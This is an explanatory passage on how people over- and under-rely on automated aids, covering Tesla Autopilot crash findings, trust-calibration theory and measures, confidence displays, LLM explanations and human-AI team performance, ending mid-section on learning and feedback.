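The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has found that drivers relied too much on Tesla's Autopilot in several fatal crashes. In March 2018 a Model X on Autopilot misread the lane markings at a motorway exit in Mountain View, California, and hit the divider. The driver, who had been playing a game on his phone, died. The board attributed the crash to Autopilot's limits, the driver's overreliance on it and his distraction. It also found overreliance in two Florida crashes, at Williston in 2016 and Delray Beach in 2019, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing its path.

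The board called for driver-monitoring standards that would limit disengagement and account for foreseeable misuse, but it can only make recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has the power to order recalls. According to Mueller and colleagues' Tesla study, the agency's official guidance on the design of such systems was almost a decade out of date in 2024.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update that made warnings more prominent and could suspend drivers from using Autopilot if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The following April, after crashes in cars that had received the update, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened another investigation into whether the update was adequate.

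Investigations like these cover only cases that ended badly, so they cannot show how often overreliance leads to a crash. Ordinary crash statistics don't help much either, because police usually leave out of crash reports that a driver was talking, texting or handling a phone, as IIHS reported in August 2026.

Interviews give some idea of how people behave when nothing goes wrong. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's systems and found that they followed safety instructions inconsistently. Most were recruited through Tesla groups on social media, and such enthusiasts may be more trusting or better informed than other owners. Suryana and colleagues argue that it is fair to hold a driver accountable for a system only if she understands what it can do and accepts responsibility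 for it. Clicking through a warning about staying alert is weak evidence that a driver does either of these things.

They also mention fatal crashes in which neither the driver nor Ford's BlueCruise responded adequately to a visible obstacle. Ford's systems had the highest driver-monitoring scores in the IIHS ratings. A camera can confirm that a driver is facing a stationary car, but she may still leave the braking to the system because she expects it to stop. In a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, some drivers failed to act in time even with their eyes on the threat and their hands on the wheel, because they wrongly expected the car to deal with it.

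## What is calibrated trust, and how is it measured?

Drivers who watch a hazard and wait for the car to brake may be paying attention, but their trust is badly calibrated if it does not match what the system can do.

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. This widely accepted definition comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to machines.

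Trust differs from both trustworthiness and reliance. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well it performs. Reliance is something the operator does, such as leaving the braking to the car. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what the operator intends to do, and the intention leads to action if nothing prevents it. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or may still prefer to fly by hand. An operator who distrusts an aid may have to rely on it because there is no other way to do the job.

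People can also learn to judge an aid more accurately without changing how they use it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) describes a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped them judge the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

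Mehrotra and colleagues trace work on calibrating trust in decision aids back to a 1987 model by Muir, and find that researchers still don't agree on a definition. Some compare trust with the system's capability, and others compare reliance with its reliability. Two studies can therefore both report better calibration even though they measured different things.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

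Lee and See describe how well trust fits a system with three properties:

- Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the system's capability. Trust above that level is overtrust and can lead to misuse, while trust below it can lead to disuse.
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.
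- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or mode (functional specificity) or to the system's capability at a particular moment (temporal specificity).

Calibration alone is not enough, because trust that is right on average can be wrong in particular conditions. Suppose a Level 2 car steers correctly through 98% of bends in dry weather and 80% in heavy rain. If a sixth of the bends its driver meets are in heavy rain, the car's average is 95%. A driver who expects 95% in all weather has perfectly calibrated trust overall, but she expects 15 points too much in heavy rain, when her trust should fall.

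The evidence behind a person's trust affects whether that trust can adjust in this way. Lee and See distinguish information about performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A driver learns about the performance of a self-steering car from months of uneventful driving. If she also knows that the car steers by camera and that rain can hide the lane markings, she can lower her trust before anything goes wrong.

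Calibrating trust does not mean making people generally suspicious. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues (1993) in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. This is a single result from one condition, in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but present this as something to investigate.

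### Asking people how much they trust a system

Researchers most commonly measure trust by asking people about it. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) introduced the questionnaire now used most frequently. Respondents rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive".

Jian and colleagues tested single words while developing the scale but published full statements, according to an expert review in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), part of a catalogue of questionnaires for research on robots. They did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that the scale skews answers towards positive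 ratings.

The scale also treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single line. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and filled in the questionnaire. Their answers suggested two separate factors, trust and distrust, and did not fit a single line. Spain and colleagues had found the same in 2008, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), which warns against reversing the distrust scores and adding them to the trust scores. A user might be confident that an agent will finish a task but suspicious of what it will do with her files. On a combined score, she could look the same as someone with no strong opinion.

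The scale may not measure trust in Lee and See's sense. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared it with a questionnaire based on their theory and concluded that the two measure different things. One of the researchers, Chancey, had led the development of that questionnaire, so an independent replication would be useful.

A questionnaire of this kind cannot measure calibration by itself, even if it is flawless. The Department for Transport review describes a 2024 survey by DeGuzman and Donmez, in which 369 Canadian users of Level 2 systems gave an average trust rating of four out of five on items from the Jian scale. Nobody can tell whether four is too high, because the rating has no units that can be compared with the car's performance. It would be better to ask drivers how many wet bends out of 100 they expect the car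 to handle.

Ratings are also only a rough guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an aid appropriately.

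### Measuring what people do

Researchers can observe reliance directly by asking the operator for an answer, showing the aid's answer and then letting the operator decide again. Suppose a plant operator classifies 200 alarms as real or false in this way. On his own he is right in 150 cases, and the aid is right in 170.

| Aid | Operator alone | Cases | What he does after seeing the aid's answer | Correct in the end |
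|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | Keeps the shared answer | 130 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | Switches to the aid's answer in 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Keeps his own answer in 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |

He ends up right in 168 of 200 cases, or 84%, which is better than the 75% he scored alone but slightly worse than the aid's 85%. If he had always picked the right answer when he and the aid disagreed, he would have scored 190, or 95%.

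The simplest measures of reliance, described in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), are how often the final answer agrees with the aid's (182 of 200 cases, or 91%) and how often the operator switches when they disagree (42 of 60, or 70%). Neither depends on whether the aid was right. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed two ratios, whose definitions *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

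- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the operator switches to the aid's answer, out of those where only the aid was right. Here it is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which he keeps his own answer, out of those where only he was right. Here it is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%.

The operator switched in 75% of the cases where he should have and in 60% of those where he should not have, so he barely distinguished between the two. If he had switched in 42 of the 60 disagreements at random, he would have scored about 82%, so his judgement about when to switch added only two percentage points.

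An older method counts every wrong answer that matches the aid's as overreliance. Under that method, the operator overrelied in 22 of the 30 cases where the aid was wrong, but in 10 of those 22 he had already reached the same wrong answer alone. Schemmer and colleagues leave those 10 out because the aid did not change his mind. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were split almost evenly between the two methods, so readers cannot compare overreliance rates across experiments without checking which method each one used.

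In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants had to give an answer before they saw the advice. The ratios can't be calculated without that first answer, but many real aids show their recommendation immediately. People who must answer first may study the case more carefully than Layton and colleagues' pilots studied finished routes. Most of the experiments also used novices, often on tasks outside their expertise. The results may therefore poorly predict how a trained operator would use the same aid at work.

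### Following too often, or in the wrong cases?

The plant operator followed bad advice 12 times and rejected good advice 10 times. Someone who looked only at the 12 might tell him to trust the aid less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check whether that would help. It distinguishes between the loss from following the aid too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

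The first step is to calculate the reliance level, which is how often the operator follows the aid when the two disagree. The plant operator's level is 42 out of 60, or 70%. The ideal is 40 out of 60, or 67%, because the aid was right in 40 of the disagreements. The next step is to imagine an operator who also follows the aid 42 times but chooses the best 42 cases. That operator would accept all 40 pieces of good advice and two pieces of bad advice, and would score 188 out of 200, or 94%.

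| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The operator, with the aid's advice | 84% |
| The aid alone | 85% |
| An ideal chooser who must follow the aid in 42 disagreements | 94% |
| An ideal chooser with no such limit | 95% |

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the operator and the aid could add to the better of the two alone, which here is 95 − 85 = 10 points:

reliance loss = (95 − 94) ÷ 10 = 0.1

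discrimination loss = (94 − 84) ÷ 10 = 1.0

The operator followed the aid about as often as he should have, but not always in the right cases. Telling him to trust it less would probably make his decisions worse. Thirty of his 42 switches to the aid's answer were correct, so if he switched less often without choosing better, he would lose more right answers than he gained.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school entrance exam questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explaining the AI's advice made people overrely on it. People did follow the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

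Another reanalysis shows that an experiment by Lai and Tan was unsuitable for studying reliance. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was so much better at this that even someone who chose perfectly between its answers and theirs would have gained little from consulting them. Always following the AI would have beaten nearly every group, so the experiment could show little about how people and an AI might do better together.

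A single score for appropriate reliance can hide the difference between the two losses. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but made no measurable difference to how well people told right advice from wrong. If an aid is usually right, people can raise their score just by following it more often.

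The ideal of 95% is too strict for most real work because it assumes that the operator can always tell who is right. If nothing in the data distinguishes a false alarm from a real one, following a good aid is sensible even when the aid turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate an upper and a lower limit for what an ideal chooser could achieve, and report that their conclusions held under both. Their method can also weight some errors more heavily, which suits a plant where ignoring a real alarm does more damage than checking a false one.

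### How drivers' trust changes with experience

Researchers have rarely applied such measures to drivers, partly because a driver supervising a car doesn't give separate answers to score. The Department for Transport review found 24 studies of trust in Level 2 systems, all of which relied on drivers' own reports. These studies are fairly good evidence of whether trust rises or falls, but much weaker evidence of whether it becomes more accurate.

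Drivers trust some functions of their car more than others. In a 2021 survey of 1,137 users in the Netherlands by Nordhoff and colleagues, 89% trusted their car to keep its speed and distance, but 70% trusted it to stay centred in its lane. Trust also varies with the road. Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that it rose during drives on rural roads in Germany and fell in towns. This is what Lee and See mean by specificity, although neither study shows that the differences in trust match differences in performance.

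Trust usually grows with use, and several studies have tried to establish whether that growth is justified.

| Study | What the researchers did | What happened to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues (2018) | Asked drivers about particular situations before and after a drive on real roads | It fell for rain, night driving and a deer on the road, among others |
| Stapel and colleagues (2022) | Had experienced and new users drive on real roads for about an hour | It did not change with familiarity |
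| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Surveyed Tesla owners and non-owners in China | It was higher among people who had used Autopilot for longer, and may have exceeded what the system could do |

Walker and colleagues interpret the fall as better calibration. Drivers became more cautious even about situations they had not met, which suggests they had learned something general about the system's limits. This interpretation is reasonable if the drivers had expected too much of the system beforehand, as they probably had with the deer.

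Zhang and colleagues' survey points towards overtrust, but it compares different people at one time, so drivers who trusted Autopilot from the start may simply have kept using it. Ebinger and colleagues (2023) suggest that sceptics can fall into the opposite pattern, avoiding a system and so never having the good experiences that might change their minds. In the survey, longer use also came with more willingness to do other things while driving, but the difference was not statistically significant.

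The results may conflict less than they seem to. On a first drive, drivers discover common limits, such as trouble on sharp bends, but learn almost nothing about rare ones. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 20,000 miles on average, and its driver covers 1,000 miles a month. She has about a 5% chance of seeing one in her first month and a 45% chance in her first year. More than half of such drivers would finish the year without seeing a dangerous mistake, so many would conclude that the car does not make them.

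In two simulator studies in Japan, Lee and colleagues (2020, 2021) tested how drivers' trust changed after malfunctions, which drivers could not predict, and after failures in conditions the system was not designed to handle. Both reduced trust, but malfunctions reduced it more. Trust tended to recover after a period without errors. When drivers had been told about the system's limits in detail beforehand, their trust fell less after failures outside those limits, but not after malfunctions.

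Whether trust should recover after a failure depends on what caused the failure. If a technician has repaired a broken sensor, trust should return. If the car failed because it cannot recognise stationary vehicles, it still can't after a month of uneventful driving, and a driver whose trust has recovered again expects too much of it. A general trust rating would not distinguish these cases, because it would rise in both.

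### When every update changes the system

Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do. A manufacturer can change a car's capabilities overnight with a software update, and a driver who spent months learning what her car could do may then have trust that still fits the old software. One could conclude that calibration is the wrong target for systems that keep changing.

Chiou and Lee broaden this objection in their paper on meaningful control, arguing that giving people information to calibrate their trust will not be enough for increasingly capable AI in complex, loosely defined work. They want designers to aim for responsivity as well, meaning the machine anticipates what people need and responds usefully in varied situations. A responsive machine would detect changes in its own capabilities and alert people in time when it could not do a task. Chiou had earlier reviewed research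 on designing for responsivity in *Trusting Automation* (2023), written with John D. Lee, who co-authored the 2004 account of calibration.

Lee and See's idea of temporal specificity already allows for trust that changes with an aid's capability, so frequent updates make calibration harder but don't make it the wrong goal. The operator still has to decide whether to follow the aid in each case, and that decision should take into account how likely the aid is to be right. Calibration also still matters when an aid is responsive, because helpful responses and timely warnings may win it more trust than its accuracy deserves, and the warnings can be wrong. Chiou and Lee were still developing a way to measure responsivity, so there is little evidence yet that designing for it works better.

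The reply is right about the goal, but in practice operators would take too long to learn from experience what an update has changed. Suppose an update lowers the plant aid's accuracy from 85% to 75%. In the next 20 cases it will make five errors on average, where the old version would have made three. But the old version would also have made five or more errors in about one in six batches of 20, so the operator could easily put the extra errors down to bad luck. He would also have to find out which answers were wrong. The developer can run thousands of test cases before releasing the update, so it is much better placed to tell him which functions have changed and by how much.

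## Which displays and procedures help people rely on an aid only when it is right?

A developer who has tested an aid can tell operators how often it is right on average, which can help people who would otherwise neglect a good aid. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Wang and colleagues of a combat identification aid, which helps soldiers tell friend from enemy. People who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more than people who did not. But the plant operator can't tell from an average which of his 200 alarms the aid has misjudged. Most remedies for overreliance therefore deal with the individual case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* sorts them into those that get people to weigh the evidence for themselves and those that help people understand the system and its reliability.

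### Showing how confident the aid is

A confidence display shows the operator an estimate, updated as conditions change, of how likely the aid is to be right. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested one with a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and respond to icing, which can make an aircraft stall. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time.

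Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This last result may be the most useful, because no display prevents every wrong decision, and pilots who treat advice as provisional can still recover from a wrong decision.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an earlier experiment on this task, in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that reported the aircraft's state, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Accurate information from either display helped, but inaccurate information left pilots worse off than those with no aid, especially when the display gave commands.

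Other experiments support showing reliability. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* cites one on a memory aid, in which people remembered more when the display explicitly showed the aid's uncertainty.

The figure has to be accurate to help. A well-calibrated aid is right in about 95% of the cases it marks 95% and in about 70% of those it marks 70%. Suppose the plant operator's aid, which is right in 170 of 200 cases, marks 120 of them 95% and the other 80 as 70%. The operator is right 75% of the time on his own, so he follows the aid in the first group and his own judgement in the second:

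120 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.75 = 174 right, or 87%

That beats the aid's 85%. Now suppose the figures mean nothing, and the aid is right 85% of the time in both groups. The same policy gives

120 × 0.85 + 80 × 0.75 = 162 right, or 81%

He would then have done better to ignore the figures and follow the aid every time. The example also assumes that he is as accurate on the alarms the aid tends to get wrong as on the rest. If he tends to get the same alarms wrong, he gains less, even if the figures are perfect.

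An experiment on weather hazards in aviation shows how much accuracy matters. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, people judged risks along a flight path with the help of probabilities of varying accuracy. The researchers scored their judgements with the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − (error with the tool ÷ error without it)

People's error fell by 41% with the most accurate tool, but by only 7% with a tool about as accurate as the weather forecasts of the time. The error is the average squared gap between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Even with good figures, people's judgements were much less well calibrated than the tool's.

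Confidence displays also fail when an aid cannot detect its own problem. A car whose cameras register heavy rain can show that its steering has become less reliable. But a car with muddy sensors may report high confidence in obstacles that aren't there, because the software estimates confidence from the same bad data.

### When a language model expresses doubt

A language model's tone is a poor guide to whether it is right, because a prompt can make its writing more persuasive without making its answer more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people tend to overestimate a model's accuracy when it explains its answers. It also summarises several attempts to correct this overestimate. In one, Bo and colleagues (2025) compared ways of guiding users, including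 highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to make reliance more appropriate, while other methods could reduce overreliance but made people slower.

Developers can also estimate a model's confidence by running it repeatedly and counting how often it gives the same answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this with a fact-checking model at Google DeepMind. The model takes a sentence written by another AI, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

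They then asked people to check the same kind of sentence and showed them different parts of the model's output. There were ten groups of about 72 people each, and one of the groups worked without the model. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 62% or lower.

| What people saw | When the model's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
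| Search results and selected quotations | Better than unaided | No significant change |
| Verdict only | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

When the aid's verdict was wrong, people who saw it with a confidence figure did worse than unaided people, even though the figure was never above 62% in these cases. The figure did not stop people from following wrong verdicts, and the difference between showing the verdict with and without it may be due to chance. A display like this needs accurate confidence figures to work, but accurate figures do not guarantee that people will use them well.

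People did better when they were shown only quotations. When the model was right, they were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people who worked alone. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, which was not a significant difference. The quoted passages may contain the answer even when the model's verdict is wrong.

### Why explanations make wrong answers convincing too

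Designers hoped that people would reject an aid's wrong conclusions if explanations exposed its bad reasoning, but early experiments did not establish this. People with explanations made more accurate decisions than people working alone, but the AI was usually much better at the task than the people were, as in Lai and Tan's test with fake hotel reviews. An explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the AI would therefore also have made their decisions more accurate.

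Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school entrance exam. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was either a written argument for the exam answer or highlighting of the words in the review that had most influenced the AI's answer.

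In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone in every condition, but adding explanations was not significantly better than showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. A pilot study with beer reviews suggests why. If a review starts with praise and ends with a complaint, and the display highlights only the praise, a reader can stop after the first sentence and agree that the review is positive. When the display also highlighted words that pointed the other way, explanations caused a smaller increase in reliance on wrong answers. The researchers then tried explaining the alternative answer only when the AI had low confidence, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

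Their AI systems are now old, and modern language models write much more fluent explanations, but this fluency has not solved the problem in the newer experiments. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a prediction for every case from GPT-4o, which is also no longer a current model. A quarter of them saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

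Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often. An unplanned analysis suggested that the more persuasive styles slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

People may also become more confident without being right more often. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time when they answered alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose. They would have done much better by copying the AI, which they had been told was right about 76% of the time.

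In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad, but they did not measurably reduce how often people corrected wrong advice either. Breaking the advice into separate parts led people to correct wrong advice less often, so a more detailed display can make them less critical.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people rely too much on AI because checking its answers often isn't worth the effort. Many experiments used explanations that were as hard to check as the task was to do. Someone who must read a long passage to answer a question gains little from an AI's explanation if judging that explanation also requires reading the passage.

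Put simply, and assuming that a check would catch any mistake, it pays an operator to check when

chance that the aid is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

Suppose an aid is wrong one time in ten, and each mistake takes the operator five minutes to fix. Checking the aid is then worth at most 30 seconds of his time. He will probably skip an explanation that takes two minutes to follow, but use one that shows him the crucial reading in ten seconds. If a better version of the aid is wrong only one time in a hundred, that limit falls to three seconds. This is close to Bainbridge's irony, because people have the least reason to check the aids that rarely fail.

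Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI:

- In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder ones, explanations reduced it, because checking an answer had become much less work than solving the maze.
- Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more.
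- People accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for being right.
- People attached more financial value to explanations that were easier to understand, and to explanations in harder mazes.

A maze suits this theory unusually well because anyone can confirm a route by following it. Many explanations offer no such check. If software explains a loan decision by listing income and age as the main factors, a bank clerk can read the list in seconds but still can't tell whether the applicant will repay. The fact-checking result fits the theory better because a verbatim quotation lets people judge the claim without searching for evidence, though Jain and colleagues did not measure effort.

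The theory also has a problem with incentives, because operators weigh what they themselves stand to gain or lose, while someone else may suffer from their mistakes. Paying people for accuracy worked in the maze, but it would be difficult in jobs where nobody finds out for months which decisions were wrong.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach is to make people do some of the thinking themselves. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt quick agreement, such as requiring a person to give her own answer before she sees the aid's, or making her wait for it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that these functions significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing people explanations.

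According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the same steps also made people follow the AI less when it was right, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose a design based on user ratings could therefore pick the one that led to the worst decisions.

The method also helped people most if they scored high on Need for Cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Requiring a first answer doesn't ensure that people think about it, and those who dislike such effort may have gained less because they typed in any answer to get past the step.

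The value of forcing people to think depends partly on whether they more often rely on AI too much or too little, and researchers disagree about which is more common. Vasconcelos and colleagues call overreliance the most frequent error in experiments with AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found underreliance to be more common, though it varied greatly with context. Where people already reject too much good advice, a procedure that makes them more independent could worsen their decisions.

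The method also requires enough time for people to form a view before they see the aid's advice. A pilot choosing an alternate airport forty minutes away can do this, as the pilots who sketched their own routes did. Designers cannot use the method for warnings that leave no time for this, such as one given to a driver six seconds before a collision.

### Cues that appear only when reliance looks wrong

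Forcing functions slow people down on every case, including those where they would have been right to agree. An adaptive cue appears only when the software infers that a person is relying on it too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested such cues with people who used a drone to inspect roads for potholes. Participants could let the drone do the inspection or do it themselves. The method works in three steps:

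1. Estimate how likely the drone and the person each are to inspect the road correctly under the current conditions.
2. Compare the estimates with what the person does. If she keeps choosing the drone when she would do better herself, treat this as overtrust.
3. Show a cue that prompts her to reconsider.

Bad weather then made the drone less reliable than the participants. The change was easy to notice because the screen became murky, the sound changed and an indicator showed a sharp drop in the drone's reliability. People without cues kept using the drone as much as before. This is further evidence that a reliability display can fail to change what people do even when it is accurate and visible.

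Okamura and Yamada measured how well people told potholes from sound road with a statistic called *d*′:

*d*′ = z(share of potholes found) − z(share of sound stretches reported as potholes)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations. Someone who finds 84% of the potholes and wrongly reports 16% of the sound stretches has a *d*′ of about 2, and someone who guesses has a *d*′ of 0. In bad weather, all four groups with cues scored higher than the group without them, and the difference was significant for the group with a verbal cue. But the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the practical benefit is uncertain. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, by the same two researchers, continues this work on detecting poor calibration as conditions change.

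Adaptive aids can also change how much information they show. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built an aid that models a person's trust and workload as hidden states. It infers trust from whether she follows its recommendations, and workload from how long she takes to respond. It then chooses among three amounts of information, since more detail may help her judge the advice but takes time to read.

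In their simulation, people searched 15 buildings per mission while a robot reported whether gunmen were inside. Searching a building in heavy armour took seven seconds. Light armour took three, but a person who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. If *p* is the chance of meeting them, light armour is faster on average when

3 + 20*p* < 7, or *p* < 20%

A person who hears only "no gunmen" from a robot can't tell whether the risk is 2% or 30%, though she should choose differently in the two cases. In a study by Akash and colleagues, the more detailed displays also showed how much danger the robot's sensors had detected. The researchers compared three adaptive policies with an aid that did not adapt, and concluded that changing the amount of information could improve performance.

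However, it is risky to infer trust from agreement, because careful and careless people both accept good advice. The same problem arises with permission prompts. The model also assumes that trust affects only whether people comply and that workload affects only how fast they respond, but a careful person may take longer because she is checking the advice.

Okamura and Yamada's method cues the person to take over an inspection when the software estimates that she would do better than the drone. The software could instead hand her the inspection directly. A cue makes more sense when the estimate is rough or when the person has information that the software lacks.

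### Do a person and an aid beat the better of the two?

A person using an aid may do better than she would alone but still worse than the aid alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect size, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A negative value means the combination did worse than what it was compared with.

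| Combination compared with | Which results | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two | People were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two | The AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two | Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
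| The better of the two | Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Combinations outperformed both where people alone were better than the AI. They also did significantly better at creating content, such as text or images, than at making decisions, but the 34 results for creative tasks were too few to establish that combinations beat the better of the two there.

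One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI's answer. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

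A simple count shows why a strong aid is hard to improve on. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify each case by whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right. For an operator who never changes an answer that he and the aid share, two conditions follow:

- The combination beats the aid if the operator corrects more of its wrong answers than he rejects of its right ones.
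- The combination beats the operator alone if he accepts more right advice in place of his own mistakes than wrong advice in place of his own right answers.

The plant operator in the earlier example corrected the aid eight times and wrongly rejected its advice ten times, so he got two fewer cases right than the aid did. He gained 30 right answers by using the aid and lost 12 that he had right on his own, so he scored 18 higher than he did unaided. If the aid were right in 190 of 200 cases instead of 170, he could correct it at most ten times and would have 190 chances to overrule it wrongly. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting an algorithm that is much stronger than they are. But they found that a person and an algorithm can succeed together even when the person shows automation bias, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes.

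The meta-analysis's results varied enormously between experiments, and its estimate of the gain over people alone may be too high, because there were signs that researchers had published favourable results more often. Most of the experiments predate current language models, but the finding may still apply to them. In the 2025 study by Bo and colleagues, which used law-school entrance questions, people's accuracy rose by 10% with a language model's help but stayed 4% below the model's own. As models improve, AI will be better than people at more tasks, and combinations lost most on tasks of that kind.

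*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues against judging a human-AI team only by whether it outperforms both the person alone and the aid alone, partly because that standard ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves point out that a person may be worth keeping if she prevents rare but disastrous errors, even when average accuracy falls. The law may also require a person to decide, in which case it is more useful to compare the team with people alone.

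### Can people learn when to trust an aid?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reply in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback.

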